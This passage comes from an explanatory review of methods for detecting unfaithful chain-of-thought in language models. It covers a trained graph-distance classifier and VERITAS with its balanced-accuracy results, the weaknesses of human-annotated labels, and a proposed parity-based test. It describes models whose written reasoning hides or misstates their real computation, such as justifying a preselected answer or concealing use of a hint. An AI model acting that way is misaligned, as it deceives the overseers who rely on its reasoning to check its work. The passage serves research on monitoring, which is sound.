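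The comparison is indirect because both graphs come from inside the model, and the one meant to represent the text contains hidden states rather than the meaning a human reader would take from the text. Shen and colleagues also trained the system on labelled chains to make the distance small for faithful chains and large for others. The distance is therefore the output of a trained classifier rather than an independent measurement of disagreement.

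*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that translates a model's internal state at a given layer into words by estimating how that state affects what the model writes later. The researchers compared pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and looked for words that distinguished their internal states at each layer and stage of the chain. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly associated with faithful chains.

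VERITAS then measures how strongly a new chain activates these words, where, and how the pattern changes, and a simple classifier decides whether the chain is faithful. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. Over five datasets, VERITAS averaged 74.9% with a Qwen3 model and 73.7% with a Llama model. It scored lower on biomedical questions, at 64.1% and 62.1%.

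Both methods depend on labels that don't come from direct knowledge of the computation. For the four datasets the studies share, annotators read the chains and looked for signs such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. They usually agreed with one another, but they could all miss the same hidden calculation. The fifth dataset contains only answers that follow a misleading hint, and its labels depend mainly on whether the chain mentions that the hint was used, though a chain that does could still misdescribe the rest of the computation.

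The mix of labels also affects how impressive the accuracies are. In the four shared datasets, 60% to 77% of the chains are labeled "faithful". On samples with the same mix, labeling every chain "faithful" would come within about a point of CIE-Scorer's accuracy on the logic and algebra questions, but fall about 6 points short on questions about common misconceptions and nearly 20 points short on the biomedical ones. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, but the internal states used for VERITAS often come from a model that didn't write the chain. Several different models wrote the chains, and Wang and colleagues fed all of them through a Qwen or Llama model to obtain the states. When the two models differ, the states can't reveal a calculation that the writing model left out of the text.

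Parity could provide better labels. Researchers could train one small model to rely on its written XORs and another to write the same chain but recount the ones in the input, then confirm the difference by flipping tokens in the chain. Because the two models write the same text, a detector could tell them apart only by using information about the computation. A detector that failed this test would have missed a clear case of unfaithfulness, though one that passed might still not work on ordinary language.

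The resampling, probing and detection studies all used models with public weights, which let the researchers restart chains and inspect internal states. Outsiders generally can't do both with the leading commercial models, so most evidence about how informative those models' chains remain comes from their developers.
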